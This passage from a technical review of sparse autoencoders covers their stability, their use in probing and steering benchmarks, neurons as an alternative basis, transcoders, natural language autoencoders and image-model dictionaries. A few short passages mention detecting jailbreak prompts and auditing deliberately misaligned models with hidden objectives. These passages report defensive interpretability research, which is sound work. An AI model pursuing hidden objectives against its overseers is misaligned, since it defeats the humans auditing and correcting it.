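The Llama dictionaries, which had 64 to 256 active latents, showed dilution. Reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the curve had dimensions. Among the latents for years, some responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

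Dictionaries of different designs had only weakly similar decoder columns, but their codes for points on a given curve were strongly similar. This supports the idea that dictionaries share shapes more than they share latents. However, the comparison was between designs, so it doesn't directly test whether curves cause the differences between dictionaries trained from different random starts.

### Where the accounts conflict

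Gerasimov and colleagues provide some evidence for both theories. About half of their TopK latents recur in nearly every run, as one would expect of common atoms. The unstable latents differ from run to run but lie in a region of activation space that recurs. To show how this could happen, they built artificial activations from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here, because 20 directions in a plane violate its distinctness condition.

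The evidence for a shared region is weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial example. By a standard measure of dimension, the unstable latents fill the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Two sets of directions that each fill so much of the space would overlap considerably in any case. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

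The two theories differ most clearly on what a latent for part of a curve represents. Peng and colleagues treat the pieces as real units. They argue that atoms with correlated strengths can produce a curve by themselves, and they recovered the shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. Bhalla and colleagues treat the whole curve as the unit and the pieces as one of many possible divisions. A continuous quantity such as temperature could test the two views, because it has no natural pieces like the seven days of the week. Separate runs should divide the scale at the same places if a common set of atoms covers it. If the divisions are arbitrary, the boundaries should move between runs while the curve stays the same.

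The two accounts also differ on dictionary size. Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to recover more stable features, provided that enough latents can be active. On the geometric account, extra latents can divide a curve more finely, and extra activity can dilute it. Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion of shared latents fell as dictionaries grew, but this doesn't settle the question, because the *number* of shared latents could still rise. The GPT-2 results are harder to reconcile with the atomic theory. With the dictionary size fixed, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. This could fit the theory if 32 was already more than K, but nobody knows K for a real model, so a bad result can be explained as the wrong choice of K. Peng and colleagues suggest looking for the setting at which learned directions overlap least, which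 would make the theory easier to test.

Results from embedding models may not carry over to the inner layers of language models. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream has a separate activation for each token and has to hold whatever the model needs to predict the next one. In GPT-2, many of the latents that failed to recur concerned parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, which matter less in a summary of a text. Persistence could therefore be lower in inner layers. It is also unconfirmed whether broad features return in these layers. In Gemma-2-2B, absorption was worse with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000, though the atomic theory allows this trend to reverse in still larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next.

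## When is a sparse autoencoder better than a simpler method?

A dictionary can be useful even if its latents aren't the model's true features, so researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The competing methods are cheap. Given texts with and without a concept, anyone can train a linear probe on the raw activations, or compute

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

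This second method, difference-in-means, detects the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along v and steers the model by adding a multiple of v. Both methods need labelled examples but no dictionary.

### Detecting a known concept

A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the activation alone, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. But if each latent stands for one concept, a classifier restricted to a few latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. The benefit should be greatest when labels are scarce or unreliable.

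In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse probing, using 16 or 128 autoencoder latents per task, with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They took activations from Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

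Trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test result makes sparse autoencoders look better than they are. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They tested whether adding latent-based classifiers to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a latent-based classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these classifiers made no meaningful difference when there were as few as two training examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. For training data with up to half of the labels flipped at random, the researchers instead compared latent-based classifiers directly with ordinary logistic regression, which did better on average.

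Classifiers built on latents also often did worse when the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A reader could not have predicted this failure from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

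The same team had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative".

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Gemma Scope dictionaries on safety-related tasks, including detecting toxic comments and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, then replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. For example, a latent with a value of 0.4 on three tokens has a total of 1.2 and counts as present. Classifiers trained on these ones and zeros had F1 scores above 0.8, and often beat both word counts and a probe on the model's activations.

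That probe used only the last token's activation, while the latent activations came from the whole text. If a long comment starts with a rude phrase, a sum over all tokens includes the latent's response to it, but the last token's activation reflects the phrase only if the model has carried that information forward.

Kantamneni and colleagues had run an experiment that shows how much this can matter. Their own latent-based classifiers also used only the last token, and beat the raw-activation baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When they took each latent's highest value over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6%. They then gave the raw activations a comparable advantage, using a probe that computes

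score = w₁(v·x₁) + w₂(v·x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations for successive tokens. The direction v picks out the concept, and a second learned direction sets the weights w, which add up to 1, so that the probe can give more weight to the most relevant tokens. With this baseline included, the latents won on only 8.7% of tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues report using 60 tasks for this experiment, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the results rest on very few wins.

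The weaker baseline probably explains part of the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues found. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against attributing all of it to the baseline, because the two studies also used different data, classifiers and ways of selecting latents. Training the stronger probe on the same toxic comments would help show how much of the advantage comes from the baseline.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected classifiers built on a few latents to cope better than ordinary linear probes with unfamiliar prompts, so they tested both on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the classifiers built on latents did worse. Because of this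 and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", though it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

### Steering towards a known concept

Latents have also done poorly at steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether different methods could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept into their answers. They took 500 concepts per test site from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three,

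3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

The table compares these results with *CLaS-Bench*, a later test of whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language.

| Method | *AxBench* (0 to 2) | *CLaS-Bench* (0 to 100) |
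|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 67.7 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 84.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 42.3 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 48.6 |
| Language-specific neurons | Not tested | 80.1 |

*AxBench* takes its concepts from the dictionaries' own labels, which ought to favour latents. But automatic labels can be wrong, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often describe single words instead of broader ideas. In concept detection, the latent with the matching label had an AUC of 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised this to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of difference-in-means and about the same as a classifier that only counts words. The latents chosen this way were no better at steering, though, with a score of 0.157. This fits the earlier evidence that the texts a latent responds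 to can be a poor guide to what it makes the model write.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that latents can steer much better when they have better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post by topic. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still did worse than prompting.

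The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, which used a different list of concepts. The new concepts may simply be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that some latent matched well, so their result shows only that some latents steer well, and a user who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting will be hard to beat in practice, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they see steering mainly as a way to check a latent's label.

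*CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a useful second test because it measures control over the language of the answer, which prompts don't always achieve. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score combines how often the answer is in the target language with how relevant the answer is. Adding "Respond in English" to a question in another language often failed, so prompting scored only 7.1 for English. But prompting beat difference-in-means by a wide margin for Swahili and Georgian.

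The sparse autoencoder version encodes texts in both languages, takes the difference between the average codes, and adds a multiple of that difference to the model's code. Some algebra shows how close this is to the plain method. Since every activation is its reconstruction plus an error, x = Dz + b_dec + e, the difference between the two languages' averages is

x̄₂ − x̄₁ = D(z̄₂ − z̄₁) + (ē₂ − ē₁)

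The left side is the plain steering direction, and the first term on the right is the sparse autoencoder's. They differ only by the last term, which is the part of the difference between the languages that the reconstruction misses. Comparing the two directions at the same layer, with pushes of the same size, would therefore measure what the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It would be weak evidence about whether single latents are good for steering.

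Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the sparse autoencoder alone. Dictionaries existed for only five of the model's layers, and the sparse autoencoder did best at layer 25, while plain difference-in-means did best around layer 20. The stated strengths aren't comparable either, because one method scales the direction to a fixed length and the other scales the code. Lamsiyah and colleagues also give the sparse autoencoder's strength as 5, while the text of *CLaS-Bench* gives 15.

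The results for individual languages suggest that the dictionaries did lose information. The sparse autoencoder scored 85 for Chinese but only 10 for Japanese and 11 for Vietnamese, while the plain method scored at least 84 for all three. This may be because the dictionaries were trained on too little text in some languages.

One exception to this pattern is a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and others, cited by both Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues. Karvonen's team wanted to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for matching text) in its code, and had few labelled examples. Switching off latents did this with less harm to the rest of the code than the alternatives. But this was a single task, and someone who can name the concept and collect examples of it should usually start with a prompt, a probe or difference-in-means.

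### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests miss what sparse autoencoders are best at. In each test, someone names a concept first and then tries to detect it or steer towards it. But a researcher may instead want to find the concept, for example by asking what popular headlines have in common. A probe can't answer that, because training one requires examples already labelled for a concept. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick the latents that best predict popularity and read their descriptions. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, that the researcher couldn't have named in advance.

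Their second argument is that errors matter less when the goal is to find hypotheses. Suppose a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines attract readers. A person or a language model can then label which headlines are surprising and test the idea without using the latent. The latent can therefore lead to the right hypothesis even if it misses half the surprising headlines, which would make it a bad detector.

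This check catches false leads, but it can't reveal a concept missing from the dictionary. Since two training runs can produce quite different latents, a researcher who wants a complete list of concepts should probably train several dictionaries.

The published case that best fits the argument is a 2025 study by Movva and others. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more engagement. In restaurant reviews, the method linked mentions of food safety to lower ratings. Peng and colleagues report that it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, topic models or counts of short phrases, and that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. These are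 strong competitors, so the result is good evidence for the method, though Movva is also an author of the position paper.

Peng and colleagues list similar uses in comparing models and training data, including two studies that found patterns few people would have thought to test for. One found that the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model OLMo2 was better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". The other examined records of which of two answers people preferred, a kind of data used to train chatbots, and found that people often chose toxic answers and often rejected ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

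Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to distinguishing AI-written text from human writing, where the target is known but the signs that reveal it are not. They trained a simple classifier on latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, keeping only latents whose descriptions predicted their activity well. Users can therefore see which described features led to each decision. The first column of results uses texts from the same sources as the training data, and the other two use texts from new sources. The last column is the share of AI texts caught when 5% of human texts are wrongly flagged.

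| Detector | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | AI texts caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 53.2% |
| Latents from the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 89.2% |
| Latents from the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 49.1% |
| Grammar and style measures | 77.9 | 72.0 | 33.6% |

The latents from the original model did much better than the fine-tuned detector on new sources. On a second collection of new texts, the advantage was smaller, with the latents catching 84% and the detector 75%.

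It is less clear that the better generalisation comes from the sparse autoencoder. When Dugan and colleagues took latents from the fine-tuned model, the classifier failed on new sources just as the fine-tuned model did. This suggests that fine-tuning had made the model too dependent on its training sources, and that the original model's activations generalise better with or without a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe on those raw activations would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The sparse autoencoder does clearly add an explanation for each decision, which matters when a detector's output can lead to a student being accused of cheating.

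In other discovery tasks, a simpler method has found the same thing. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The latent often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences labelled as grammatical did look wrong. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. But logistic regression on the raw activations pointed to the same problem. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences much more accurately than the regression did, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

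They had a similar experience with a data set of human and AI writing. One latent that responded mostly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that punctuation activated it most.

Simpler methods have also worked well in audits of whole models. In a 2025 exercise, investigators looked for the hidden objective of a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Sparse autoencoders were among their tools, but searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative.

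Kantamneni and colleagues do see a possible advantage for latents. A simple classifier finds a single direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while a sparse autoencoder can separate it into several independent patterns. Latents are also convenient because sites such as Neuronpedia already describe them. On this evidence, a sparse autoencoder is most worth trying when a question may have many separate answers and the researcher can check each one afterwards. If one pattern dominates the data, a simple classifier will probably find it too.

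### Are neurons good enough?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability research company, challenged this premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, including an example that Cammarata had helped to find in the image classifier InceptionV1. In that example, a feature for cars seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons, but nothing later in the network uses that combination.

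On this view, most neurons that appear to mix unrelated things started with a single idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The meanings are connected, but the connection is clear only to someone who knows how the neuron developed.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These rough figures come from preliminary checks and depend on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata calls the essay that presents them an informal working hypothesis.

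The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many alternative MLP blocks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on every pass through the model, its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

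A third test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible values could. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 2.9% increase is small. If the model's loss were 2.0, it would rise by about 0.06, whereas one dictionary's reconstructions added 0.16 to Llama-3.1-8B's loss. The two edits aren't equivalent, though, because deleting weak neuron activations leaves everything else in the residual stream intact, while the dictionary had to reconstruct the whole stream. Removing the weak activations also doesn't explain the strong ones. If 5,000 neurons took part in processing a token at one layer, 390 would be left to explain, which is more than the number of active latents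 in most dictionaries.

The 95% figure has the same weakness McCann pointed out in detection scores for latents. When the comparison text is random, a description as broad as "sport" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to baseball. The figure therefore can't show which kind of unit is easier to interpret.

Focusing on strong activations also helps explain the contrast with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which gave neurons low ratings across their whole range of activity. The models also differ greatly in size. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, since the model depends most on them, but they agree that some neurons are polysemantic.

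Small average effects could still hide large effects on unusual inputs, where models are most likely to misbehave. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the work but asks what text it used. The post suggests testing jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It reports no such tests, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the results fail. Most evaluations of sparse autoencoders have the same gap.

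Few studies compare neurons and latents directly, and their results are mixed. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering with language-specific neurons scored 80.1, almost twice the score of the sparse autoencoder in the same model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 in which neurons were better than latents at separating facts about places. By contrast, Fereidouni and colleagues found latents more monosemantic than neurons and easier to use for precise edits.

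Before Goodfire, others had proposed using a model's neurons or related built-in parts as units for explaining it. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Ye and colleagues (2025) and Arora and colleagues (2026) among them, and say that comparisons with these units should establish what a sparse autoencoder adds. That is a fair demand, since neurons need no further training, leave no reconstruction error and are certainly part of the model's computation. A study that uses a dictionary should now include neurons as a baseline, although the new results don't show that dictionaries are unnecessary.

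### Two other ways to learn an explanation

Transcoders keep the encoder, decoder and penalty of the standard recipe but change the target. They take in the input of an MLP block and predict the block's output, y, instead of rebuilding their own input. If ŷ is the prediction, the loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each latent then describes one step of the computation. Its row of W_enc shows which input directions activate it, and its column of D shows what it adds to the output. A sparse autoencoder trained on y could show what the block wrote to the residual stream, but not which inputs caused it.

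Researchers can also link transcoders in different layers. Suppose latent i in an early block has the decoder column d_i, and latent j in a later block has the encoder row w_j. The first latent's direct contribution to the second one's reading is

z_i (w_j·d_i)

if we ignore the rescaling of the residual stream and anything that attention or other blocks do in between. Adding up such contributions gives a map of how a model reached its answer.

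Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to study language models from Anthropic. As Peng and colleagues describe it, when a model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a final digit of 5 and another a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to 95. In another case, after the model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "starving rabbit". These are discoveries in the sense of the position paper, because nobody would have known to train a probe for them. Experiments that changed the latents supported the account of the rhyme. A map needs to be checked with such experiments because a transcoder can reach the right output by steps that the MLP block doesn't take.

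Natural language autoencoders have no dictionary and encode an activation as ordinary text instead of a list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second, shortened copy is used to rebuild the activation from that text. As with sparse autoencoders, the aim is to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

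Text consists of whole words, so training can't adjust it in small steps as it does a latent's value. The first copy therefore learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The second copy learns to predict the activation from the descriptions. Both copies are first trained on summaries of the preceding text, after which they explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60–80% by the end of training.

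The main benefit of describing activations in text is convenience. Anthropic says in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders, while anyone can read text. A description is also not limited to a fixed list of latents. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

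They also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with the tool found the cause more often than agents using the baseline methods, and could do so without seeing the model's training data. This is an advantage when an auditor doesn't have that data and so can't search it by meaning.

The descriptions can contain false statements, however. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the descriptions to be accurate or even readable. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keep them readable.

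The earlier worry about powerful encoders is greater here because the encoder is an entire language model, which could draw conclusions from an activation that the original model never drew. The team therefore checked important findings with other methods. In the rabbit example, now repeated with Claude Opus 4.6, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related details to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description captured, though imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

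A sparse autoencoder's latents are quick to compute, even over many tokens, whereas a natural language autoencoder has to write several paragraphs for each activation. Latents are therefore better for searching a large collection of text, and the written descriptions are more useful when examining a few puzzling answers closely. Anthropic has kept working on both methods. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, a month after natural language autoencoders appeared, includes preliminary work on a "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder.

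## How has the method been adapted to models that see and make images?

A sparse autoencoder is trained on vectors, so the encoder, decoder and loss can stay the same when the studied model handles images instead of text. Researchers have to change what they feed in and how they interpret the latents. Instead of one activation vector per token, an image model usually computes one for each patch in a grid over the image, and many also compute a single vector for the whole image. Researchers can use that single vector to study what an image shows, but they need the patch vectors to study where in the image something appears.

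In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a model that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft. The model's last stage computes 768 numbers at each position of a 7 by 7 grid, so every photograph supplies 49 activations. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on these activations and collected the 50 patches that activate each latent most. One latent responds to the struts between a biplane's wings, and another mostly to the windows of business jets. A third responds mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Drawing a latent's 49 values over the photograph gives a coarse heat map of where it is active.

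Image encoders don't output words, so researchers can't project a latent's decoder column onto a vocabulary to see what the latent promotes. For a classifier, a partial substitute is to compare the column with the last layer's directions, one per class, to see which classes the latent supports. Sharma instead blurred patches and switched off latents, using random patches and random latents as controls, and concluded that the evidence for a class is often spread over several regions and latents.

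### Latents in image encoders

Much of the early work on single neurons used InceptionV1, the classifier that Cammarata has since reinterpreted. Recent studies mostly use encoders, which turn a picture into vectors for other programs to use. OpenAI's CLIP was trained to bring each picture's vector close to the vector for its caption. Meta's DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how far each CLIP latent sticks to one subject. They scale the latent's values on a large set of images to run from 0 to 1, giving aₙ for image n, and use DINOv2 to compute the similarity sₙₘ of each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

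score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but that could not produce the high scores the paper reports. Suppose three images have values of 1, 1 and 0.5, the first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 0.2. The pairs' weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives a score of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

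To check the score against human judgment, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56% when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other to 94% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

At each of five sites in CLIP, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best dictionary latent scored 0.57 to 0.73 with BatchTopK and 0.82 to 0.86 with Matryoshka training. These dictionaries were the same width as the layer, so the improvement can't come from having more units.

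But this comparison puts the original units at a disadvantage. Most of them are coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons, and they are active on every image. After scaling, an ordinary image might get 0.5 instead of 0. If ten koala photographs out of 1,000 images had a value of 1 and all the rest 0.5, pairs of koala photographs would carry less than 0.04% of the weight, and the unit would score badly even though its ten strongest images all showed koalas. Latents avoid this problem because they are zero on most images. Scoring only the strongest images of each unit, or using real MLP neurons, would be a fairer test, especially now that Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones to interpret.

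### Unfamiliar pictures

If latents stand for general properties, a classifier that uses them might be more accurate on new kinds of pictures. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classifiers used an encoder's own vector, and others used the latents computed from it. They then tested the classifiers on other pictures of the same classes, and the table gives the percentage classified correctly.

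| Test pictures | DINOv2 | DINOv2 latents | CLIP | CLIP latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs held back from training | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that sparse autoencoders improve performance on unfamiliar data. Across three encoders and four unfamiliar datasets, the latents did better than the ordinary classifiers in five of twelve comparisons. They did worse on artistic pictures with all three encoders, and worse in every row for the third encoder, ResNet. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that more tuning might have raised the ordinary classifiers' scores. These mixed results agree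 with the probing results on text, where latents seldom beat a classifier trained on the raw activations.

They also tested whether latents match broader categories. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree of concepts, so for each latent they found the smallest branch containing every class that activates it, then measured what share of the classes in that branch activate it. At layer 36 of DINOv2's 40 layers, 90 latents were activated by several classes and by every class in their branch. These branches included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group of sharks and rays.

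### Archetypal autoencoders

Dictionaries for image models are as unstable as those for language models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed, and matched directions between runs to maximize their similarity. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.54.

Their remedy is to build every direction out of data. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters, place the cluster centres in the rows of a table C, and define the dictionary (with directions as rows here) as

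D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. Training adjusts the weights and keeps the centres fixed. With centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a direction could be (1, 0.5), halfway between the first and third, but never (−1, 0). The term Λ lets each direction differ from its average by a limited amount, because strict averages reconstruct the activations less well.

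With this rule, the average similarity between runs rose to 0.93, and explained variance was almost the same as with plain TopK (89.3% compared with 89.5%). Older methods such as convex matrix factorisation were equally stable but explained only 55% to 67% of the variance. An archetypal dictionary with 16,000 latents includes one that responds to barbers but not to their customers, and another that responds to the shadows of dogs.

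It is less certain how much of the stability comes from geometry. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations first, which normally makes their average zero. Short vectors in every direction are then among the permitted averages, so the rule restricts a vector's length more than its direction. Their published code also starts latent j at cluster centre j, so runs that share the same centres begin with the same dictionary whatever the seed. Starting an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same centres would show how much this initialisation matters.

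Two further tests suggest that the directions are better, whatever the cause. In the first, with 32,000 latents, the average similarity between a class direction in ConvNeXt's last layer and its nearest decoder direction rose from 0.17 to 0.56. In the second, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a known set and checked whether the presence of each object could be read from a single latent. The readings were right about 95% of the time for archetypal dictionaries and 80% to 83% for standard ones. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the standard dictionaries did little or no better than that. However, archetypal dictionaries contain near-duplicates. The largest overlap between two directions was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

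### Why picture latents and text latents separate

Many latents in a standard dictionary trained on CLIP embeddings respond only to pictures or only to text, even though CLIP places a photograph of a dog near the words "a photo of a dog". Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute this partly to the training objective, which rewards only reconstruction.

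A small example shows how the split can pay. Let c be a direction for dogs, p one for being a picture and q one for being text, all of length 1 and at right angles. The two vectors are

x = (c + p)/√2 and y = (c + q)/√2

which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A dictionary with columns c, p and q needs two active latents for each, with values adding up to 1.41. A dictionary that has x and y themselves as columns needs one latent for each, with a value of 1. Sparsity therefore favours separate latents for "picture of a dog" and "text about a dog", and the two codes then have nothing in common. It is the same incentive that produces a "blue square" latent instead of "blue" and "square".

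Kaushik and colleagues prove that if a fully split dictionary exists for a set of matching pairs, another dictionary gives the two members of each pair overlapping codes and activates at most one more latent per input. But their proof adds a new latent for every pair, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size can do this.

Their training method uses matching pairs and adds a group-sparse penalty. If z is the picture's code and w the text's, the loss is

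‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(zⱼ² + wⱼ²)

Suppose each code has one active latent with a value of 1. The penalty is 2 if the two latents are different and √2, about 1.41, if they are the same, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty. During training, the method also masks the same random set of latents for both inputs before applying TopK. TopK then selects from the remaining latents, so those that are rarely selected get more training and fewer end up dead.

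Researchers tested whether matching pictures and text have similar codes. They classified pictures by comparing each picture's code with the codes for the class names. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents, 32 of them active.

| Representation | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK latents | 66% | 42% | 30% |
| Group-sparse latents | 81% | 53% | 35% |
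| Group-sparse latents with masking | 84% | 55% | 37% |
| Original CLIP vectors | 92% | 69% | 69% |

Sharing clearly improves, but on ImageNet the best dictionary still loses almost half of CLIP's accuracy. Some of the gain may simply come from the decoder biases, since the new method has separate ones for pictures and text while the standard autoencoder has only one. A separate bias can absorb whatever all pictures have in common, such as p in the example, so the latents don't have to represent it.

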